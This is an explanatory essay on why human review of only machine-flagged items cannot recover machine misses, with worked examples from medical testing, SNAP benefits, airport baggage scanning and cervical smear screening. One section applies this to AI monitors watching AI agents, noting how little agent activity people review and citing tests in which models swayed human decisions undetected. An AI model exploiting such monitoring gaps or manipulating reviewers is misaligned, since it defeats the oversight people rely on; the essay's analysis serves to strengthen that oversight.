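# Why human review of only machine-flagged items cannot recover machine misses

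## How flagged-only review works and where its limit comes from

Many organisations have to find something rare in more material than their staff could ever look through, such as a weapon among suitcases, an abnormal cell on a microscope slide, or a laundered payment among millions of honest ones. In a common arrangement called flagged-only review, a machine screens all of the material and people see only the items it flags as suspicious. Airports, pathology laboratories, law firms and banks use versions of it, and AI companies now use it to monitor their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Reviewers can dismiss harmless items that the machine flags, but they cannot catch a threat that it misses, however skilled or careful they are, because they never see the item.

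The machine usually gives each item a score for how suspicious it looks and flags every item that scores above a threshold that the operator sets. A lower threshold produces more flags and fewer missed threats. Flagged items are either threats (true flags) or harmless (false alarms), and unflagged items are either threats (machine misses) or harmless (correct passes). Reviewers separate the true flags from the false alarms. Nobody reviews the unflagged items, so the misses stay mixed in with the correct passes.

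Precision is the share of flagged or reported items that are real threats, and an operator can calculate it from the reviewers' decisions. Recall is the share of all real threats that the machine, or the whole system, finds. To calculate recall, the operator also needs to know how many threats the machine missed, and flagged-only review provides no information about that. To learn the elusion rate, which is the share of unflagged items that are threats, the operator has to review some of those items.

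### The recall formula

The machine has recall r, and h1 is the probability that a reviewer confirms a real threat the machine has flagged. People also examine a share s of the unflagged items, and when one of these items is a threat, they recognise it with probability h2.

Now follow a single threat through the system. With probability r the machine flags it, and a reviewer then confirms it with probability h1, so the threat comes to light by this route with probability r·h1. With probability 1 − r the machine does not flag it. Someone can still find it, but only if it lies in the share s that people open and they recognise it when they see it, which has probability (1 − r)·s·h2. No threat can take both routes, so the probabilities add:

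system recall = r·h1 + (1 − r)·s·h2

In flagged-only review, s is zero and the formula reduces to r·h1. Since h1 cannot exceed 1, the system's recall cannot exceed r, the machine's recall. Any threat a reviewer wrongly dismisses lowers the system's recall further.

The term h1 covers every step that must succeed between the flag and the confirmed finding, including someone reading the flag. If reviewers pick unflagged items at random, s is the share of unflagged items they review. If they follow a clue, s is the share of missed threats that the clue leads them to review.

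The same arithmetic applies to medical testing. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, modelled a quick antigen test for COVID-19 that detects 70% of infections, followed by a laboratory test that detects 90%. If only people who test positive take the laboratory test, the pair detects 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of infections, fewer than either test alone, and the order of the tests doesn't change this. Among 100,000 travellers of whom 50 carry the virus, the antigen test finds 35. Confirming the positives takes 3,034 laboratory tests, reduces the number found to 32 and cuts false alarms from 2,999 to 60. Retesting the negatives instead raises the number found to 48, but it produces 4,938 false alarms and takes almost 97,000 laboratory tests. In the notation above, retesting the negatives means accepting every flag without a check (h1 = 1) and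 opening every unflagged item (s = 1), so recall is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 97%.

### A million items and a hundred threats

Suppose a screening system handles 1,000,000 items, 100 of them threats. The machine flags 1,000 items, of which 80 are threats and 920 are false alarms, so its recall r is 0.8 and its precision is 8%. Reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged threats, which gives 72, and dismiss 95% of the false alarms, which leaves 46. The system reports 118 items. Review has raised precision from 8% to 61% and lowered recall from 80% to 72%.

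The reviewers did very well, judging by the reports they passed on. They removed 874 false alarms and mistakenly dismissed eight threats. But 20 threats remain among the 999,000 unflagged items, an elusion rate of about one in 50,000.

Suppose the operator also reviews a 1% random sample of the unflagged items. This adds 9,990 reviews, ten times the existing workload. The sample will contain 0.2 threats on average, so if reviewers recognise 90% of those, they will catch an average of 0.18 more threats. There is a more than 80% chance that the sample will contain no threats.

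Random sampling has other uses. It can measure r, with a precision that depends on how many misses the sample contains. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, reports that people checked 600 records an initial filter had excluded and found four real faults, which put the filter's recall between 70% and 95%. Sampling can also give the flagger a reason not to let faults through. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a training scheme in which one AI model, the auditor, flags suspect answers from another, and a judge examines every flagged answer plus each unflagged one with a fixed probability. The auditor is penalized for any miss the judge finds, so it can't do well by flagging nothing. If r is zero, the recall formula reduces to s·h2, which is the minimum recall under such a scheme. At a sampling rate of 1%, that minimum is at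 most 1%. This is a reasonable deterrent for an auditor that expects many rounds, but it catches very few misses in any one round.

### What a full search would return

The operator could have people review all 999,000 unflagged items. If h2 is 0.5, they find 10 of the 20 missed threats and system recall rises to 82%. If h2 is 0.1, they find 2 and it rises to 74%. Each extra threat found takes about 100,000 reviews in the first case and 500,000 in the second, compared with 14 reviews per confirmed threat among the flagged items. If reviewers wrongly report 5% of harmless items, as they did with the flagged ones, the full search also adds almost 50,000 false reports.

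A great deal therefore depends on h2, and there is no reason to expect it to equal h1. A threat that the machine missed may well be hard for anybody to detect, or people may share the machine's particular blind spot. Pokharel and colleagues explain that when two medical tests agree more often than chance would predict, the second detects more infections among people who tested positive on the first and fewer among those who tested negative. Dependence can also have the opposite effect, with each test detecting patients the other misses. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* derives the product of the two recalls by assuming that the tests err independently, then gives a pair for which that assumption is false. Antibodies against the COVID-19 virus can take weeks to appear, by which time a test for the virus itself is likely to be negative.

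The size of the effect follows from a standard result in software reliability. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses it to work out how often a flaw slips past both an AI system that writes code and a second one that checks it: the product of the two failure rates, plus the covariance between them, a measure of how far the two tend to fail on the same cases. The same step works for a machine and a reviewer. Let h be the share of all threats that the reviewer would recognise if shown every item, and c the covariance between the machine's misses and the reviewer's. The chance that both miss a threat is (1 − r)(1 − h) + c. Dividing by 1 − r gives the reviewer's miss rate on the threats that the machine missed, and from there

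h2 = h − c/(1 − r)

and, by the same reasoning applied to the flagged threats, h1 = h + c/r.

In the million-item example, a reviewer with h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.5 would recognise 82% of all threats, and one with h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.1 would recognise 74%, but the first would recognise five times as many of the threats the machine misses. Their records in flagged-only review would be identical because those records depend only on h1. To measure h2, an operator has to plant known threats among the unflagged items or have people search without seeing the machine's flags, as in experiments that measure how much the finds of people and the machine overlap.

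The way people search may change h2. Ghanem argues that reviewers who read the machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of the machine, and cites experiments in which people relied less on a machine when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing its answer. If that carries over to screening, reviewers who know that the machine has passed an item will find less in it than reviewers who don't. Ghanem presents the effect of the order as a hypothesis still to be tested.

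### The case for the design: a lower threshold

Flagged-only review raises the machine's recall, r, by letting the operator set a lower threshold. If flags led straight to action, with no one to dismiss the false alarms, the threshold would have to be much higher and the machine would catch fewer threats. The comparison so far leaves out this benefit because it holds recall fixed at 80%, a level that is practical only because people review the flags.

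Disease programmes choose their tests on this principle. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on diagnosing neglected tropical diseases, recommends a highly sensitive test first, to identify everyone who might be infected, and then a highly specific test only for those who test positive. Because few people need the second test, it can be slow and expensive.

The table below illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. It assumes that the machine gives 90 of the hundred threats scores that are suspicious to varying degrees, and scores the other 10 just like harmless items. As before, reviewers confirm 90% of the threats they see and dismiss 95% of the false alarms.

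| Items flagged | Threats among them | Threats reported | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96, with no reviewers | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 72 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 79 | 496 |
| 100,000 | 91 | 82 | 4,995 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 49,995 |

With 46 false alarms in either case, the machine alone finds 50 threats and the machine with reviewers finds 72. The 1,000 reviews therefore add 22 detections, which is the best argument for the design.

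The next rows show diminishing gains. Going from 1,000 flags to 10,000 adds 9,000 reviews and flags about seven more threats. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 90,000 reviews and flags fewer than three more. By then, nearly all of the 90 suspicious-looking threats have been flagged, but only one of the ten that look ordinary has, because a threshold that flags 10% of harmless items also flags 10% of the threats that score like them. For these threats, lowering the threshold works no better than reviewing a random sample, and it works worse for a threat disguised well enough to score below the average harmless item.

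Real systems also require increasingly more review for each additional failure caught. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a program that locates tissue in digitised microscope slides and flags slides on which it may have failed. One threshold sent 31.4% of the test slides to review and caught 61.9% of the groups of slides that contained a failure. A second threshold caught 95.2% of those groups but sent 71.2% of the slides to review. Among the unflagged groups, 10.4% contained a failure at the first threshold and 2.9% at the second.

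Muric and Minton (2026) formalize this argument in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Their system rejects items scored below a lower threshold, accepts items scored above an upper one and sends the rest to people. They assume the machine's scores are calibrated, meaning that 95% of items scored 0.95 are positive. The expected number of lost positives is then the sum of the scores of all items below the lower threshold. Muric and Minton also assume that reviewers never err, but this does not reduce the loss because reviewers never see these items. In their simulations, with 10,000 items per run, lowering the lower threshold recovered more true positives, while moving the upper one made little difference.

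They also work out how to allocate a fixed number of reviews to get the most correct decisions. The value of reviewing an item with score p is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the reviews should go to the items with scores nearest 0.5. Reviewing an item scored 0.001 corrects a thousandth of an error on average, so a planner who follows this rule will never send the lowest-scored items to review. The rule is sound as long as those low scores are accurate. But a machine can be calibrated overall and still give scores near zero to every instance of one rare kind of threat, and reviews assigned by this rule will not find those misses.

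### Food benefits: the multiplication in a current proposal

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. A state's payment error rate is the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. One way to lower the rate is to have an experienced reviewer check cases before the money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates an AI system that reads the case files and flags discrepancies for those reviewers. The simulation uses real error data from federal quality checks in 2024 but assumes how well the AI and the reviewers perform, and Chohlas-Wood calls the technology largely unproven for this purpose.

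Flagged-only review corrects a share r·h1 of errors, where r is the share of errors the AI flags and h1 is the share of the real errors it flags that reviewers correct. If the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file, such as a wage that a caseworker typed in wrongly, and reviewers correct 80% of those, together they correct 64% of the visible errors. Some errors leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The AI flags none of these, so r is zero and reviewers correct none of them.

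Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that start at or above the 6% line, reviewing only what the AI flags brings 19 below it. In California this takes little staff time. Massachusetts is still above the line when reviewers run out of errors that the AI can detect, so more staff time does not help.

Chohlas-Wood then varied the assumptions one at a time. If the AI flags only 60% of visible errors, 17 jurisdictions reach the target, and if it flags all of them, 21 do. The results are the same when reviewers correct 60% or 100% of flagged errors, as expected if the two rates are multiplied. Changing which errors the AI can see has a much larger effect. With a narrower set of visible errors, 14 jurisdictions reach the target, and with a broader set that includes undisclosed income, all 27 do.

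The alternative is a combined design, in which reviewers first work through the AI's flags and then search unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model ranks as most likely to contain an error. This brings 26 of the 27 jurisdictions below the line. Searching by risk ranking alone, with no AI flags, reaches 25, but in the typical jurisdiction where both designs succeed, it costs about seven times as much as the combination. The ranking keeps the search of unflagged cases affordable because it finds far more errors per hour than a random sample would.

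However, the gain from 19 to 26 depends on a generous value of h2. In the simulation, a ten-minute check of one part of an unflagged case has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part, including errors the AI could not have detected. A reviewer who reads the same file as the AI will find no more trace of an undisclosed job than the AI did. The 50% is plausible only if reviewers go beyond the file, such as by asking the applicant or an employer, and ten minutes is not long for that. The combined design can also miss errors because a case that has received one flag gets no further search. Washington, D.C. is the only jurisdiction the design fails to bring below the line. It removes 55% of the error dollars there, and the target requires removing about 57%.

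### Human overseers and AI monitors

The formula applies to a dispute in AI security. AI companies use monitors, which are AI systems that read the activity of other AI systems and flag suspected misbehaviour. A monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, and one common answer is to keep people involved because people fail differently. Sceptics reply that people also share blind spots, since they learn from the same textbooks, and that teams of programmers working separately have made the same mistakes in the same hard places. Ghanem accepts that people share blind spots but argues that the important question is whether a person's misses coincide with the machine's, which should happen less often than it does between two models trained on similar data. That argument is about h2, which has no effect under flagged-only review because s is zero. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues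 (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of AI agents inside the leading companies, nearly all of it chosen from what monitors have flagged. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. The paper calls human reviewers the last line of defence against what monitors miss, but reviewers who see only flagged activity cannot catch those misses. They can still remove false alarms, which makes a lower threshold practical, but even h1 is open to doubt. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws throughout the agents' activity, flagged or not, and counting how many get past both the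 monitors and the people. That would measure system recall directly, at least for the kinds of flaw that the testers thought to plant, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind that covers the human reviewers.

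## Checked baggage: officers who see only the bags that set off an alarm

American airports use an almost pure form of flagged-only review to screen checked bags. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency responsible for airport security, screened about 1.4 million checked bags a day before the COVID-19 pandemic. TSA's *Checked Baggage Capability Maturation Roadmap* (2023) describes three levels of screening.

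At Level 1, most bags pass through an explosives detection system, a computed tomography (CT) scanner with software that analyzes its images. The scanner X-rays the bag from many angles and builds cross-sectional images. According to Martz and Crawford's *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (2009), the software then divides the images into separate objects, estimates the density of each one (and on some machines its atomic number), and compares the results with the values for known explosives. An object that falls within the range for explosives and has enough mass sets off an alarm, which flags the bag. A bag that sets off no alarm goes to the aircraft.

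At Level 2, an officer studies the images of an alarmed bag on a screen and clears the bag if the marked objects look harmless. At Level 3, officers open the bags that remain and test them for traces of explosive. Explosives specialists or the police deal with anything these officers can't clear.

In February 2026, Punta Gorda Airport in Florida began running a new system of this type, in which officers receive an image only when the software raises an alarm. According to Airport Improvement (2026), a trade magazine, nearly 95% of checked bags pass with no further screening and officers have to touch fewer than 1%. So they clear at least about four out of five alarmed bags from the image alone.

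Some bags reach officers without an explosives alarm. Oversized bags go straight to Level 3, as do bags with a region too dense for the X-rays to penetrate and bags that the conveyor system has lost track of. In each case, the equipment has detected that it could not complete the screening. A bag that the software scanned in full and wrongly passed is not sent to an officer, so for those bags s in the recall formula is zero and system recall is r·h1.

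### Why people see so few bags

In November 2001, Congress ordered that scanners screen all checked baggage on US flights by the end of 2002. To be certified, a system must handle at least 450 bags an hour, not counting the time officers take to resolve alarms. At that rate, an officer who looked at every bag from one machine would have eight seconds for each.

Sending only some bags through the scanner would also have saved time, but not much, according to an earlier report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. If the required probability of detection is 95%, at most 5% of bags can skip the scanner, even if the scanner never misses.

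The alarms create most of the remaining work. CT measures how strongly an object absorbs X-rays, which gives little information about its chemistry, and some foods, cosmetics and plastics have about the same density as explosives. The National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013) found that TSA gave priority to a high detection rate and accepted many false alarms as a result. TSA estimated that each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time. At 1.4 million bags a day, one point adds 14,000 bags to resolve each day.

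The rates vary widely. Butler and Poole (2002), writing for the Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposed the 2002 deadline, put the false-positive rate of the early machines at nearly 30%. At that rate, the whole country would have about 420,000 alarms a day, and at Punta Gorda's rate it would have about 70,000. One figure comes from a critic and the other from a single new installation, so they don't measure a national trend, but both totals are far below 1.4 million.

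This design applies the earlier argument for a lower threshold. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) calls it "detection-first", as opposed to a "throughput-first" design that puts the flow of bags ahead of detection.

False alarms still limit which explosives the scanners detect. The committee noted that the deployed scanners were set to detect only certain explosives, and that fewer false alarms would allow work on detecting others. Adding an explosive to the list tends to cause more false alarms, because harmless goods that resemble it also set off the scanner. A bag containing an explosive that isn't on the list may set off no alarm, and then no officer sees the image.

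### What officers do with correct alarms

Certification tests only the machine, and Martz and Crawford point out that the requirements do not test the people at Levels 2 and 3. The certified detection rate is therefore an estimate of r and contains no information about h1.

Evidence on h1 comes from Swiss research on cabin bags, where officers normally look at an image of every bag. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with professional screeners at two international airports. Screeners worked without automation, with software that raised alarms for them to resolve on screen, or with software whose alarm was final. The third arrangement, called automated decision, gave the best combined detection by screeners and software. It produced slightly more false alarms, but still an acceptable number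 for an airport.

Detection was better and false alarms were more common when officers could not overrule the software, so the system must have caught a larger share of the threats in that arrangement. If officers treat bags without alarms the same way in both automated arrangements, the gap between the two hit rates is r(1 − h1), the share of threats that the software flags and the officer then clears. The experiments therefore imply that h1 is below 1, but the ranking of the three arrangements doesn't show how far below. If software flags 90 of 100 bombs and officers clear one in ten of those, on-screen resolution misses nine bombs that an automated decision would have sent to a search.

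If Punta Gorda's rates applied nationally, automated decision would require officers to open about 70,000 checked bags a day instead of fewer than 14,000. Cabin bags are easier to search because the passenger is standing nearby. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues recommend considering automated decision for cabin baggage, but their results don't settle whether the extra searches would be worthwhile for checked bags.

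Officers have a reason to distrust alarms, because the machine's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is close to zero in checked baggage. Martz and Crawford remark that, because most alarms are false, specialists often use "probability of false alarm" to mean the probability of any alarm. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research group CASRA, cites several studies in which people complied with automated alarms more often when a larger share of the alarms was correct. The National Academies committee was also concerned that screeners who expect an alarm to be harmless may be less likely to recognise a real threat.

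An alarm can also draw attention to the wrong part of a bag. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) reports a study in which 112 screeners were worse at detecting knives when alarms pointed to the wrong place. CASRA concludes that screeners need clear instructions to inspect the whole image whenever an alarm occurs. Knives are legal in checked bags, so this failure doesn't matter there. But officers at Level 2 also work through marked objects, and if they look only at those, they are reviewing only flagged items inside the bag too. The government keeps the on-screen procedure secret, so the public doesn't know how much of the image officers must examine. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) concludes that a protocol for resolving alarms could improve screeners' detection with three-dimensional images.

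The cabin-bag experiments are also relevant to h2, the chance that a person recognises a threat the machine missed. Experienced screeners were good at finding improvised bombs without software, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially on both. This suggests that experienced officers looking through unflagged bags would find some assembled bombs. However, experiments have to include many more threats than screeners see at an airport, and people search differently when threats are rare.

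### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, their miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Later studies co-written by Wolfe found the effect in trained radiologists and in TSA officers.

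Eye-tracking studies give part of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that when only about 2% of images contain a target, people look directly at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target. They also become more reluctant to report one, so both hits and false alarms fall. Some of the misses may be hasty responses, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always answer "absent" can get into the habit of answering too quickly. A chance to correct the answer should help with those errors, but it can't help with an object they never looked at.

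The effect grows as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 rarest items, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the journal article on the same data, reports that a logarithmic curve relating detection to frequency fits the results closely (adjusted R² = 0.92). The players were members of the public, so the exact rates may not apply to officers.

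Reviewers searching unflagged items are therefore likely to have a much lower h2 than h1. In the earlier example of a million items, 8% of the flagged items were threats, compared with one in 50,000 of the unflagged items. The game players found 27% of targets that appeared at a rate of 0.15%, which is 75 times higher than the rate among the unflagged items. Even if reviewers did as well as those players, searching all 999,000 unflagged items would find only about five of the 20 missed threats, or one for every 185,000 or so reviews, and they could do worse.

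Rarity affects the review of flagged items too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. The 8% in the example is below that 10% threshold. But the machine shows reviewers of flagged items where to look, so they only have to judge what it found. Officers searching unflagged bags would get no such help, and they would have about 1.3 million bags a day to search, almost certainly with no bomb in any of them.

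### Planted threat images

Threat image projection addresses the rarity of real threats by inserting fictional ones into the images officers see during their normal work. TSA did not yet use it for checked bags when it published its roadmap in 2023. The agency planned to develop and demonstrate the software, then deploy it in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, but the office responsible had no funds set aside for the work.

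The roadmap presents the technique mainly as a way to monitor officers and assess their training. It suits that purpose because software records whether the officer clears a planted threat, which gives a direct estimate of h1 for the kinds of threat in the image library. But in checked baggage the officers see only alarmed images, so a threat planted there has in effect already set off the alarm, and their answers can't show how often the scanner would have missed it.

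Planting has a weaker record as a cure for the rare-target effect. If one alarmed image in 50 contained a planted threat, officers would see threats 2% of the time, far more often than they do now, but in the laboratory people still find a smaller share of targets at 2% than at 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common, and telling people whether they had answered correctly, raised the detection of rare targets. This also raised false alarms, which at an airport means opening more bags.

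In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra images with known cancers did no better than screening the images twice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn. These results come from laboratory tasks and medicine, and officers who see planted images every day for years might respond differently. For now, planted images seem more likely to be useful for measuring h1 than for raising it much.

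### How anyone would find out about a missed bomb

The scanners' own records don't show misses. Garrick, a member of the National Academies committee, shows why in *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage*, an appendix to its report. He traces six possible outcomes for a bag, including one in which the software clears it at once. His method uses ordinary airport data to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but it assumes that no bag contains a real threat, as is usually the case. Extending it to real bombs would require probabilities for which there is hardly any data.

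At Punta Gorda's rates, examining a random 1% of unflagged bags nationally would add about 13,000 reviews a day to 70,000 alarms, a modest increase. But the sample would almost never contain a miss, so it could not measure the machine's recall. That requires testers to send known threats through the scanner.

To certify a scanner, laboratory staff run one set of bags containing a single threat each and another set containing none, and count the alarms. The government keeps the required detection rates secret. The test bags contain no fragile, perishable or valuable items, so they differ from real luggage, and the National Academies committee reports that false-alarm rates can be substantially higher at airports than in certification. Detection rates may differ too. Martz and Crawford write that they knew of no evidence presented to their committee that scanners detect as much in the field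 as they did in certification. By 2023 TSA used a test kit when installing a scanner, but was still working out how to use such kits to measure whether detection declines as scanners age.

In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office reported that TSA had revised its detection requirements for checked baggage but faced challenges in deploying equipment that met them. Until that equipment is installed, officers still see only the images that the older machines flag.

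*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites much more alarming miss rates from undercover tests, as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from press reports of tests at passenger checkpoints, where officers examine people and cabin bags, so it can't be used as the miss rate for checked baggage. An undercover test measures the performance of the complete system, r·h1, in a single number if the testers introduce the threat at the start of screening. But it can't show whether the machine or the officer failed unless the testers also know whether the bag set off an alarm.

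### A second check on bags that raised no alarm

People are poor at finding very rare threats, so the second check could be another scan. In a hypothetical model from the National Research Council report, each scan has a 90% chance of detecting a threat and a 20% chance of a false alarm.

| Rule for sending a bag to officers | Threats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One scan, one alarm | 90% | 20% |
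| Two scans, both alarm | 81% | 4% |
| Two scans, at least one alarms | 99% | 36% |
| Three scans, at least two alarm | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Five scans, at least three alarm | 99.1% | 5.8% |

A rule that requires alarms from both of two scans is flagged-only review with a machine as the reviewer, and it detects fewer threats than one scan. The rules for three and five scans do better on both detection and false alarms because a threat that one scan misses can still set off an alarm on the others. They need three or five times as many scans, plus equipment to route and track the bags.

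These gains assume that the scans err independently. The committee argues that this is reasonable because a bag shifts slightly on the conveyor between scans. That shift should help when the bag's position caused the miss, but not when the software isn't set to detect the explosive. If all of the 10% of threats that one scan misses are of the second kind, no number of scans will detect more than 90%. The committee therefore limits the model to threats that a CT scanner could potentially detect.

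TSA has also considered using information about passengers. In its roadmap, it proposes a trial that would automatically send the bags of passengers selected for extra scrutiny to the hand-search area. The National Academies committee suggests a milder version, scanning those passengers' bags with more sensitive settings. With either approach, officers might see some bags that the ordinary settings would have cleared. Under TSA's proposal, s in the recall formula would be the share of missed bombs that are in selected passengers' bags, but there have been too few real attacks to estimate it.

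## Cervical smears: reading only the fields a machine selects

An airport scanner flags whole bags, whereas the imaging systems used in cervical screening flag small areas of a single slide. The slide holds a smear, a sample of cells from a woman's cervix, which the laboratory checks for abnormal cells that may come from a treatable precancerous change, or lesion. According to *MAVARIC*, a 2011 report by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues on a randomised trial in Greater Manchester, about 1.2% of smears in England at the time were high-grade (moderately or severely abnormal) and about 6% were low-grade (borderline or mildly abnormal).

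A cytoscreener reading a smear by hand searches the entire slide under a microscope, which took about five minutes in the Manchester laboratory. Senior staff check any slide that the cytoscreener suspects. In England, slides called negative also got a rapid review, in which another member of staff looked over the whole slide in about 90 seconds.

The ThinPrep Imaging System, made by Hologic, replaces most of the reader's search of the slide. It scans the slide and selects 22 fields of view, each the area visible through the microscope at one time. A motorised stage moves the slide from field to field. According to labelling from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, if none of the 22 fields contains anything abnormal, the reader completes the diagnosis without looking further. If one does, the reader reviews the entire slide. A competing system, the BD FocalPoint, works the same way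 with 10 fields.

This is flagged-only review within a slide. In the recall formula, r is the chance that the selected fields include abnormal cells, and h1 is the chance that the reader recognises them. One suspicious cell is enough to trigger a full reading, so the machine doesn't need to find every abnormal cell. Selection matters most on slides with few abnormal cells.

FocalPoint also ranks slides by how likely they are to be abnormal. It labels up to a quarter of them "no further review", and the laboratory can report those as negative without anyone looking at them. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, a review article, treats screening without a human reader and machine-assisted reading as separate designs, but FocalPoint combines them.

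### The MAVARIC trial

Between March 2006 and February 2009, Kitchener and colleagues collected smears from 73,266 women and included 72,837 in the study. They randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to paired reading, in which staff read each slide with a machine's help and then again manually. The manual readers didn't know which slides had already had a machine-assisted reading, so their reading of the paired group was an independent human search of every slide.

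Each reading went through the laboratory's usual checks, including rapid review, so even in the machine-assisted reading, a person looked quickly over the whole of most negative slides. The worse of the two results determined the woman's care. Women with high-grade smears went to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Most women with low-grade smears had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and went to colposcopy if it was positive. The main outcome was CIN2+, a lesion serious enough for doctors to treat, confirmed from a tissue sample.

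Doctors found CIN2+ in 707 women in the paired group:

| | Machine-assisted reading positive | Machine-assisted reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Manual reading detected 660 of these lesions and machine-assisted reading detected 608, a relative sensitivity of 0.92. The 95% confidence interval is 0.89 to 0.95 in the report's results and in the journal article, *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, but the report's executive summary gives the lower limit as 0.85. For CIN3+, the most serious lesions, relative sensitivity was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99). Specificity, the share of women without CIN2+ who were correctly cleared, was 97.3% for machine-assisted reading and 96.8% for manual reading.

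If manual reading detects 79% of all CIN2+, as an earlier estimate suggests, machine-assisted reading detects 6.3 percentage points less. The trial's design counted the methods as different only if the loss exceeded five points. Kitchener and colleagues had not expected the result and recommended against adopting machine-assisted reading.

Their method probably understates the loss slightly. The machines failed to process 1,721 slides, 3.6% of the paired group, and the researchers used the manual result for both readings of those slides. This reflects what a laboratory would do, but it means the two readings could not differ on those slides.

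Machine-assisted reading was much faster. In a timing study near the end of the trial, the first reading took 1.3 to 1.6 minutes with a machine and 5.3 to 5.4 minutes by hand. Records of full working days showed a smaller gap, 3.0 to 3.2 minutes against 6.4 to 7.0. Staff read 66 to 75 slides a day with the machines and 40 to 42 without. But equipment costs offset most of the savings, so the cost per CIN2+ detected was almost the same, £2,892 with the machine and £2,838 by hand. A model of 10,000 women screened throughout their lives predicted 72 cancers and 13 deaths with machine-assisted reading, compared with 69 and 12 with manual reading.

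In the trial, independent manual reading of all 48,271 slides found 83 lesions that the machine-assisted method missed, or one for every 580 slides. At 5.35 minutes a slide, that is about 52 hours of first reading per extra lesion. This workload is bearable because about 1.5% of the women had CIN2+, far more than the share of bags that contain a bomb.

### How much of the loss came from field selection

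A panel of two cell pathology specialists and the trial's laboratory coordinator re-examined the selected fields for 61 of the 83 lesions. In 46 cases the fields contained abnormal cells that the original reader had missed or misjudged. In the other 15 the panel saw no abnormal cells in the fields, so the machine had failed to select them. FocalPoint had marked six of those 15 slides "no further review". Machine selection therefore caused about a quarter of the losses the panel could examine. The panel could not classify the other 22 cases, mostly because the system could no longer display the fields. Depending on what those slides contained, selection caused between 18% and 45% of all 83 losses.

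Applying the one-quarter share to all 83 missed lesions suggests that, of the 660 lesions manual reading detected, about 20 were missed because the machine chose the wrong fields or released the slide, and about 63 because the reader did not recognise what the fields contained. In the recall formula, that makes r about 97% and h1 about 90%. The true value of r is probably lower, since rapid review had already rescued some slides.

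The counts also overstate how clearly machine errors can be separated from reader errors. The panel looked for reasons behind 39 of the reader errors and found that in seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. People reading by hand overlap their fields, so a cell at the edge of one appears nearer the centre of the next. They can also compare an odd-looking cell with the rest of the slide. A reader restricted to selected fields can do neither, so some of these misses are partly due to the design. However, every slide the panel reviewed came from a woman with a lesion. If the panel members knew this, they may have been readier to call a cell abnormal than a cytoscreener reading routine slides.

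The trial cannot separate the effect of seeing fewer fields from the effects of working faster or finding the work duller. All five cytoscreeners who used the machines strongly agreed that the work was more monotonous, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading by hand. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* lists greater job satisfaction and less fatigue among the benefits of these systems, but that was not the experience in Manchester. Separating the effects would require having people read the selected fields at the pace of manual reading.

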